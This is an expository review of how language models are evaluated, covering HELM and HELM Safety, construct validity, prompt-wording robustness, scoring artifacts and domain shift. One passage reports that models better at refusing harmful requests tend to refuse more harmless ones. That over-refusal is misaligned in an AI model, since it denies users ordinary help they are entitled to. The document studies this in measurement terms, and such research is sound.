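Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original HELM "quite heavyweight" and introduced *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark of general capabilities that ranks models only on accuracy, by how often each beats the others. They dropped robustness and fairness because both had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer models. They left safety to a separate benchmark.

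That benchmark, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), arrived a year later. It combined five existing test sets, including BBQ for social bias, a set of plainly dangerous requests, and one that checks whether models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Automated judges score the replies on all but BBQ. The project kept measuring social bias but replaced the toxicity rate with harmfulness ratings. The safety score does not use the word counts or the toxicity classifier, though the software's home page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists bias, toxicity and efficiency among the available metrics.

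This is close to the arrangement that the 2022 paper criticized, with accuracy measured on one set of tasks and safety on another. It is practical because harmful requests produce enough failures to compare models. But it doesn't measure how safely a model behaves while summarizing articles, and its average can hide large differences between tests. In November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 across the five tests despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. GPT-5 averaged 0.98, so the benchmark has little room to separate the best models.

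Volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and leaderboards remain available, but the leaderboards will receive no new results.

### Cost, weak metrics and the choice of seven

The 2022 study took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. It used about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 of paid access to commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. That is far less than the millions of dollars it can cost to train a large model, but it is a lot for a small research group. The expense was high enough that *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used HELM to test ways of making benchmarks cheaper to run. The extra metrics account for only part of the expense. Measuring bias and toxicity means analysing text the models have already written, whereas measuring robustness and fairness requires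 new answers to altered questions. To save money, the team used at most 1,000 questions per scenario and three sets of solved examples, and acknowledged that some of the reported differences may not be statistically significant.

A more serious worry is that people will trust a weak metric more because it appears in a well-known benchmark. The racial bias score, for example, uses lists of White, Hispanic and Asian surnames but has no list for Black people. On the story questions, all but three models scored 0.667, the maximum, which means that every surname the metric counted came from a single group. The team noted that models rarely used any of the listed names there, so the score probably reflects the word lists more than prejudice. Even the accuracy scores had problems on summarization, where human readers preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries that HELM used to grade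 them.

The team was open about much of this. It wrote that the validity of its bias measures had "largely not been verified", and said it chose Perspective API over newer classifiers because researchers had studied its flaws thoroughly. It also published every prompt and reply, so anyone with a better metric can rescore the same text. This openness is useful to researchers, but less useful to people who see only a leaderboard.

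Critics can also question HELM's choice of seven metrics. The team listed the 32 properties that AI conferences treat as research topics, then kept those that an outsider can measure from a model's outputs and probabilities alone. It excluded privacy because measuring it requires knowing how the developer built the model, and security because it depends on the wider system. The method therefore selects for what is feasible to measure, and can exclude a property regardless of how much it matters to users.

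HELM's main response is to publish a list of what it lacks. The 2022 list included user experience, the ability to trace claims to their sources, medical text and languages other than English. HELM Lite later filled some of these gaps with medical exam questions and translation, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) added a leaderboard for Arabic. The list shows readers where the scores don't apply, which few benchmarks do as thoroughly. But it doesn't keep existing metrics in the grid. Calibration disappeared from the main leaderboard when companies stopped sharing probabilities, although a confident wrong answer can do as much harm as before.

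## The case for starting from the claim being made

HELM's team published a racial bias score without verifying that it measured racial bias. On the claim-first view, evaluators should check this before they score anything. The idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to computer systems.

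One of their examples is software that US healthcare providers use to pick patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but trained it to predict who would cost the most. Black patients often have less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. A held-out test would have missed this, because the software could predict costs accurately and still pick the wrong people.

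### From a broad concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, an instrument (the test and its scoring rules) and the resulting scores. They argue that machine learning researchers often skip the precise definition, which leaves it unclear what the scores measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives harmlessness as an example of a concept with a contested definition. Harmlessness could cover insults, dangerous instructions, bad medical advice and much else. Wallach and colleagues work through one part of it, text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might limit this to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. This step fails if the list is wrong. For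 example, members of those groups might point out that it omits slurs or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

Next, the evaluator turns the definition into an instrument, for example by writing guidelines for human annotators and a program to add up their counts. The instrument may be faulty even if the definition is fine, because annotators may misread the guidelines or a bug may drop one of the patterns from the total.

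The evaluator then has to choose which outputs to score. If the model will advise people on disability benefits but the sample consists of recipes, the count will be close to zero whatever the model is like. Even with a good sample, a company can go wrong at the last step by reporting a low count as proof that its model is harmless when nobody has checked for dangerous instructions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write that last step as a piece of logic:

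M(F) ∧ A → I

Any conclusion drawn from the measured performance of a set of models depends on further assumptions. A clean held-out test needs few assumptions to support a conclusion about similar unseen data, but the conclusion that a model is harmless needs many more. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state the conclusion first, list the assumptions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

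### Kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and describe several kinds of evidence for it. Four of these come up most often in AI evaluation.

**Content validity** is how fully a test covers the concept and nothing else. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still fail at similar problems with larger numbers.

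**Predictive validity** is how well scores predict other things that should be related to the concept. The healthcare software had poor predictive validity because its estimates of need did not match patients' health.

**Convergent validity** is how well scores agree with other measures of the same concept. Those other measures need to be sound. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, but that agreement wouldn't reveal the flaw they share.

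**Discriminant validity** is how distinct a test's scores are from measures of other concepts. A bias test lacks it if its scores mainly reflect how well models reason.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. One benchmark was BBQ, the test of social bias in HELM Safety. A BBQ question might describe a man and a woman going to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may pick the man out of prejudice or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were stronger on average than its correlations with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release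 a model.

Convergent validity was also weak for safety. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests often ranked models differently, as did benchmarks for bias, and some pairs were negatively correlated. A good result on one refusal benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a good result on another. The weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad, because safety may combine several separate properties, much as doctors score newborn babies on five signs that need not go together.

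Desai and colleagues also sorted some of the benchmarks by scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or automated judge) and found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two safety tests may therefore agree partly because both use an automated judge.

### One ability or several

Tests of different capabilities, by contrast, agreed with one another rather too well. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. To check this on individual questions, the researchers used a standard model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

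P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a single ability score, θ, for each model should predict its answers on both. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them, first with one shared θ per model and then with a separate θ for each benchmark. They measured the chance that the predictions would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. When they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, using separate scores raised that chance by only about 0.01. When they paired a refusal benchmark with one for over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one), the gain was 0.06. Refusal and over-refusal need separate scores because models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

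Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a single number per model explained most of the variation across their 24 benchmarks. This is good news for ranking models by accuracy, because the ranking is stable, but on the claim-first view it warns that the benchmarks may not measure the separate abilities they are labelled with. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind a large set of leaderboard scores seemed to be a proxy for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model that separates size from capabilities, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on scaling laws.

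A high "reasoning" score can rank a model correctly against others while giving little evidence about its reasoning in particular.

### What 445 benchmarks did

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark makers follow this kind of advice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each one.

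About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, but that figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

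The review has its own measurement problems. Two experts separately reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. A paper that gives no evidence of its benchmark's validity may still describe a good benchmark.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

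| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | Clear about the task, but mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that concept | Arithmetic slips can lower scores; its makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one |
| Choose representative questions | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
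| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Doesn't arise, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs a held-out set; models later did much worse on fresh questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Not done by its makers, though later researchers did it |
| Justify its validity | Explains how it improves on older problem sets, but not how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

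They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that treating it as a test of logical reasoning requires more caution.

### Testing with real users

Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of validity in one setting may not hold in another. Some researchers conclude that evaluators have to study systems in use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, take misinformation as an example. Evaluators can read a model's statements to check whether they are false, which is all that a benchmark of factual accuracy covers. They need experiments with people to learn whether people believe the statements, and they need to study the wider systems that carry the statements to learn how they spread.

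They point to medicine, where trials come before approval and monitoring continues afterwards. A US database of reported side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mainly in young males, which led to a warning and new dosage advice. Monitoring might similarly show that the code a model writes works but that users misunderstand it, and developers could then add a readability test. A review that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) goes further and proposes measuring how people's own capabilities change as they keep using a system.

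NIST has tried a version of this in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their rules, and with people using them for an everyday task. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores for three of them, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

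| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break the rules | People doing everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they did different tasks, but the kind of test clearly made a difference. B looked worst with everyday users, and C with fixed prompts. This may be partly because there were so few fixed prompts, three for B and eight for C, and one of C's asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The scores for tests with people also include the testers' own opinions. But by the annotators' ratings alone, B still scores worse with everyday users than with fixed prompts (3.58 against 2.29), and C still scores better (3.56 against 6.30).

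Realistic testing still requires assumptions. The spoiler task stands in for protecting private or dangerous information, but an application that withholds the ending of a television series may still reveal someone's address. Studies with people also tend to be too small to catch rare harms, and NIST's annotators worked on only 508 dialogues. NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

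### Disputed concepts, new models and past progress

People will probably never agree on what "safe" means, but Jacobs and Wallach argue that evaluators don't need to agree as long as they say which meaning they are using. Two companies with different definitions could then both have valid tests, and readers would know not to compare the scores. It would also be clearer when a dispute that looks technical is really about values. This seems right. A company could still choose the definition that suits its model, but readers can object to a bad definition only if the company publishes it.

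A more practical worry is that validation takes time, while new models appear every month. But much of the work is on the test rather than the model, so evaluators can reuse it. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on models from before and after October 2024 and found similar patterns in both groups. The original study took about 1,050 hours of processor time, but they have published the data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with little computation. This answers the objection for correlations between benchmarks, but not for long user studies, which may well finish after the company has replaced the model.

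Finally, benchmarks drove decades of progress with little of this theory. Weidinger and colleagues accept that benchmarks gave researchers shared directions. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how, in the late 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA, tired of grand promises about AI, began to judge projects on narrow problems with shared data and hidden test sets. The same approach later produced the protein structure models whose developers won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

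But those successes rested on narrow claims. The protein contest directly tests whether a model predicts the structure. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that researchers making the broader claim that ImageNet tracked progress in image recognition also need evidence that its results hold on other versions of the task. Salaudeen and Hardt's ImageNot experiment provides that kind of evidence, so the best support for the accuracy-ranking view is itself a validity study. Salaudeen is also one of Weidinger's co-authors, as is Bommasani, who helped lead HELM.

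## Whether rewording a prompt changes the result

On all three views, a score should describe the model, not the evaluator's wording. Evaluators can check this by asking the same questions in other words. Prompt robustness is how little a model's results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. A robust model does equally well on "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?"

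The first large studies found that many models were not robust. Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread, which varies only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and separators. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *State of What Art?* (2024), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use similar measures.

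### Ways to measure prompt robustness

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy with the best wording minus the accuracy with the worst. Here it is 75% minus 50%, or 25 percentage points. The average accuracy over all 16 answers is 62.5%.

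*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording (all-wordings accuracy, 50% here) and in at least one wording (any-wording accuracy, 75%). The first is a worst case for people who need a right answer every time, and the second is a best case for people who can try again.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measure consistency as the share of a question's wordings that draw the model's most common answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. The main weakness is that a model scores a perfect 1 on a question if it gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

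The spread, by contrast, can miss changes that cancel out. If the model got question 1 right only in wordings 3 and 4, every wording would score 50% and the spread would be zero, even though two of the four results depended on the wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, avoid this by calculating how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Score each answer Y as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question i right, and p̄ the average of those shares. As with any result scored 0 or 1, the variance of Y is p̄(1 − p̄), or p̄ − p̄². Adding and subtracting the average of pᵢ² splits this in two:

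Var(Y) = [average of pᵢ² − p̄²] + [p̄ − average of pᵢ²]

The first bracket is the variance of the pᵢ, which shows how much some questions are harder than others for this model. The second is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variation within each question as the wording changes. So:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

In the example, p̄ is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Only question 3 varies with the wording, so V_prompt is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.0625, which leaves about 0.172 for V_item. Romanou and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean the share of the variance due to wording, which here is 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%.

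Because brittleness is a share, it can be high even when wording hardly matters. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in every wording and the other two right in half of the wordings, its average accuracy is 99% but its brittleness is 51%. A model that guesses at random also has a brittleness close to 100% if there are enough wordings, since no question is reliably easier than another. Readers therefore need to see the accuracy as well.

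### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran over 1,800 tests on two commercial models and several open-weight ones. They changed the prompts in four ways: damaging words with typos, odd spacing or deletions; padding the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks; adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrasing the question. An automated judge checked 2,400 of the prompts with damaged words, the kind most likely to lose necessary information, and found only five that no longer contained what a reader needed to answer.

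The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind, so the means overstate the harm from a typical change. The prompts were also heavily corrupted, since by default each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. Paraphrasing, the change closest to rewording, barely lowered Claude's performance and slightly improved Llama's. The researchers suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models to process, which would make this test too easy.

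Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models score similarly on these tests, leaving wording as the main difference. Guessing could be another reason on questions as hard as GPQA's.

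To see whether wording affected rankings, the researchers ranked six open-weight models before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though the differences may be small, because even one swap between neighbours counts. With six models, one such swap gives a Spearman's rho of 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average rho of 0.91, equivalent to one or two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks had a much larger effect, with rho between 0.63 and 0.67.

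The main limitation is that the researchers ran each prompt only once. Some answers would have changed on a second run of the same prompt, and the calculation counts that variation as an effect of wording. The researchers therefore describe the wording share as an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are also no longer current models.

### Repeated runs and newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the effect of wording from random variation between answers. They gave four models questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same one. In the other combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common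 misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Wording therefore does affect results, although Brittlebench's figures probably also include some random variation.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in a tenth of the words to imitate hitting a neighbouring key. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points, or by 14.7 points with its reasoning mode on, although the two modes were almost equally accurate on the original questions. In the open models studied more closely, adding fillers such as "um" did almost no harm. The researchers attribute most of the damage to typos breaking familiar words into rare tokens. On mathematics problems, though, many of the failures came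 from typos in numbers, which can change the question.

Other evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In Brittlebench, reasoning slightly reduced the drop in Claude Opus 4.5's score when words were damaged, from 2.8 points to 2.4. But Faghih and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen-3 models lowered by 10.9 points the share of MMLU questions they answered correctly in every wording. In their earlier study, on four other benchmarks, reasoning had made the same family of models more consistent.

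*AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original a model's inventions are, compares results from six versions of one creative prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.8 and 6.6 depending on the version. It beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on two of the six, tied on one and lost on three, so an evaluator who used only one version could have ranked either model higher. Each score is an average of only ten responses, so some of the variation is probably chance.

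Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger and fine-tuned models were less sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that including solved examples also reduced sensitivity. They measured how much the effects of word combinations on the model's output score changed, and many of these effects changed even when the answer did not. Measuring them may help developers find hidden weaknesses, but users, who see only the answer, would not notice these changes.

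### Different questions, different robustness

Kamal and colleagues compared factual questions with opinion questions, such as items from political and values surveys, using four families of open models. Average consistency was 0.849 on the factual questions and 0.787 on the opinion ones. Paraphrasing had little effect on either (consistency was 0.938 and 0.888). Changing the order of the answer options had by far the largest effect (0.485 and 0.328), but most of the gap between the two kinds of question remains when option order is left out (4.6 points, down from 6.2).

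Researchers use surveys to describe a model's political leanings. If the model's answer changes when "agree" moves from the top of the list to the bottom, the result reflects the order of the options as well as the model's leanings. But rewording doesn't always change how models answer questions that have no right answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test of choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased prompts, the researchers found no reliable shift in the choices of four models.

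Rewording may also matter less when an instruction is precise. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that when an instruction's average score was higher, its scores varied less across versions. They attribute this to specific terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs". Part of the pattern may arise because scores are capped at 100, so a high average leaves little room to vary. They also deliberately made some versions more ambiguous, so a worse answer to those versions is not necessarily a failure of robustness.

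In healthcare, rewording a prompt could change a diagnosis. Alkaeed (2026) tested general and medical models on exam questions in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, and reports that they mostly handled synonyms well but did worse when the sentence structure changed. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text. With synonyms, it gave the same diagnosis but ignored the requested format. With the sentences rearranged, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs.

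The study is a reason to test medical systems with several wordings, but it is weak evidence about today's models because it used old ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Some of the rewording also seems unsafe. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). A clinician would need to check such changes before anyone could blame the model for a different answer.

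### The model or the marking

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring, since a reworded prompt can lead a model to give a right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. In an extreme case from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a program could read only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies to one paraphrase, compared with at least 94% for three other versions of the prompt.

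In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and compared the usual scoring methods with an automated judge that had the correct answers. On ARC, a science test, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when its most probable option was taken as its answer, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

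The rankings also became steadier. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, so better scoring did not remove all the instability. On a mathematics test, where the usual scoring already recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with either method. The remedy is therefore careful scoring, which does not always require a judge.

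The objection probably applies to part of Brittlebench. Its scoring program counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts the letter inside a special tag. When the researchers added quotation marks to prompts with solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 10.7%, far below what guessing would give, so many of its replies probably lacked a readable letter. This is a problem for anyone whose software depends on the format, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability to answer the questions.

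Scoring can't explain all of the differences between prompts, however. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and all 12 templates led to the same result on between 52% and 88% of the questions. On the mathematics test the figure was 68%, so the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on about a third of the questions.

The highest agreement, 88%, came from GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a hard test of facts. Faghih and colleagues found that this model gets only about 16% of such questions right, so most of the agreement was probably on wrong answers.

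Faghih and colleagues' study is the best answer to the objection because it let 13 models answer freely and used scoring that accepts equivalent answers. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points between the original questions and the paraphrases. But for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original and paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, even though 23% of its results changed, because its gains and losses cancelled out, as in the example of zero spread.

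Faulty paraphrases could account for some of these changes. In their later study, Faghih and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with their automatic checks on 97% to 98% of paraphrases. If the other 2% to 3% changed the question, and the errors were spread at random, between 15% and 22% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one bad paraphrase. A single bad paraphrase can make a model appear to fail the whole question when scored by all-wordings accuracy. In *State of What Art?*, human checkers accepted only 84% to 90% of the machine-written instructions.

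The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Poor scoring has exaggerated how much a prompt's wording changes overall scores and rankings, but the wording does change many individual answers.

### How many wordings to use

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to report. For an average score, the deciding figure is s, the standard deviation of the score from one wording to another. Averaging over k wordings reduces the error from the choice of wording to s/√k, so reducing it to a target t takes:

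k = (s/t)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and the evaluator wants a standard error of 1 point, nine wordings are enough. With Hua and colleagues' judge, the standard deviation on ARC was usually about 1 point or less, so one wording would be enough. With Gemma 2's probabilities it was 28 points, which would require 784 wordings, so the evaluator should fix the scoring instead.

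When comparing two models, s should be the standard deviation of the gap between their scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) separates wording effects that raise or lower all scores together from those that change the models' ranking. For example, if a harder wording lowers both models' scores by 3 points, the gap between them stays the same.

All of this assumes that the wordings test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends keeping the task, content, answer format and scoring fixed. Otherwise, averaging mixes the results of different tests.

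No number of wordings is enough to establish a model's worst-case score, because each new wording can lower that score but never raise it. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a Llama 2 model's average worst score was 29.2 with one wording, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven. Adding wordings can also lower, but never raise, the share of questions answered correctly under every wording, and it can widen the spread of scores but never narrow it. Evaluators should therefore choose the number of wordings in advance, report it, and compare only results that use the same number.

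Brittleness also depends on the number of wordings. With k randomly chosen wordings, the formula captures on average (k − 1)/k of the true variation within a question, so it misses a quarter of that variation with four wordings and a tenth with ten.

A few extra wordings may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tests whether small models are good enough for certain tasks, using the main prompt and three paraphrases. None of the 28 combinations of model and task passed with any wording, so the wording did not change the verdict. If some had passed with two wordings and failed with the other two, the evaluator would have needed to test more wordings.

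Testing several wordings need not take much more computation. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, asked only some of the questions in each wording and used a statistical model to estimate the remaining results. On MMLU, they could estimate how scores varied over 100 templates with the computation needed to run two. For most purposes, an evaluator could start with about five checked wordings, calculate s, and add more wordings only if the error is too large for the decision.

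### What happens to rankings

Rewording is mostly a manageable problem when the aim is to rank models by accuracy, because it seldom puts a poor model ahead of a good one if the scoring is sound. In the later study by Faghih and colleagues, ranking models by ordinary accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of questions they got right in every wording, with Kendall's tau between 0.83 and 0.93. Giving models equal practice before testing might also help by making every model familiar with the benchmark's format, though it would not by itself show how well a model handles other wordings.

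Rankings are less reliable when models have similar accuracy. Among 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other, the more accurate model had the lower all-wordings accuracy in 40 pairs, and the reversal was statistically significant in 16 of those. A 2-point lead on one prompt is therefore little evidence that users will notice it.

Even an average over many wordings can hide differences in how consistently models answer. Suppose model A gets half the questions right in every wording and never gets the others right, while model B gets each question right in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries five random wordings of a question and needs at least one right answer, A succeeds on 50% of questions and B on 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five answers must be right, A still succeeds on 50%, but B succeeds on only about 3%.

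Faghih and colleagues examined 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. In 53% of the pairs, the better model depended on whether one success in five attempts was enough or all five had to succeed. Most of these reversals were small, and the gaps under both criteria were larger than 2 points and statistically significant in only eight pairs. In one of those pairs, tested on whether models send correct requests to other software, GPT-5.4-Mini led Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points when all five attempts had to succeed but trailed it by 6.8 when one was enough. Which of the two is better depends on whether the user can try again, so more data would not settle it.

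## Whether a good score carries over to a new field

Moving a model to a new field changes the subject, the vocabulary and often what counts as a good answer. Researchers call it domain shift when the cases a model handles in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. An evaluator may want to know how well the model does in the new field as it stands, or how well it does after domain adaptation, which is further training for that field. These need separate measures because a model that starts badly may adapt well, and may lose other abilities in the process.

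### Using the model as it stands

The simplest measure is the performance gap, the accuracy on the old test minus the accuracy on the new one:

gap = A_old − A_new

A small gap isn't necessarily good news, since a model that guesses in both fields has no gap at all. A large one may only mean that the new test is harder for every model. Effective robustness allows for this by asking whether a model does better in the new field than its old score would predict:

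effective robustness = A_new − f(A_old)

Here f is a curve fitted to the scores of many other models on both tests. Suppose it predicts that a model scoring 80% in the old field will score 68% in the new one, and that a model scoring 90% will score 79%. Model X scores 80% in the old field and 74% in the new one, which is 6 points above the prediction, so its effective robustness is +6 points. Model Y scores 90% and 77%, which is 2 points below the prediction, so its effective robustness is −2 points. Y is still the better choice for work in the new field because it gets more answers right there. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers looking for training methods that make models less dependent on familiar data.

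The measure only makes sense if a model's score on familiar data predicts its score on new data fairly well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that it often does. Accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data across variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

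They offer a possible explanation based on normally distributed data, and a simple version shows how it works. Suppose cases of two kinds centre on the points μ and −μ, with equal random noise of size σ in every measurement. A classifier that gives the measurements weights w is right with probability

A_old = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the new field weakens the signal by a factor α and multiplies the noise by γ, the number inside the brackets changes by the same factor for every classifier:

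Φ⁻¹(A_new) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A_old)

On this stretched scale, all the classifiers lie on one straight line. If α/γ is one half, an accuracy of 84.1% becomes 69.1%, and 97.7% becomes 84.1%. But if the noise grows more in some measurements than in others, a classifier that relies on those measurements loses more accuracy. Two classifiers with the same score on the old data can then score differently on the new data.

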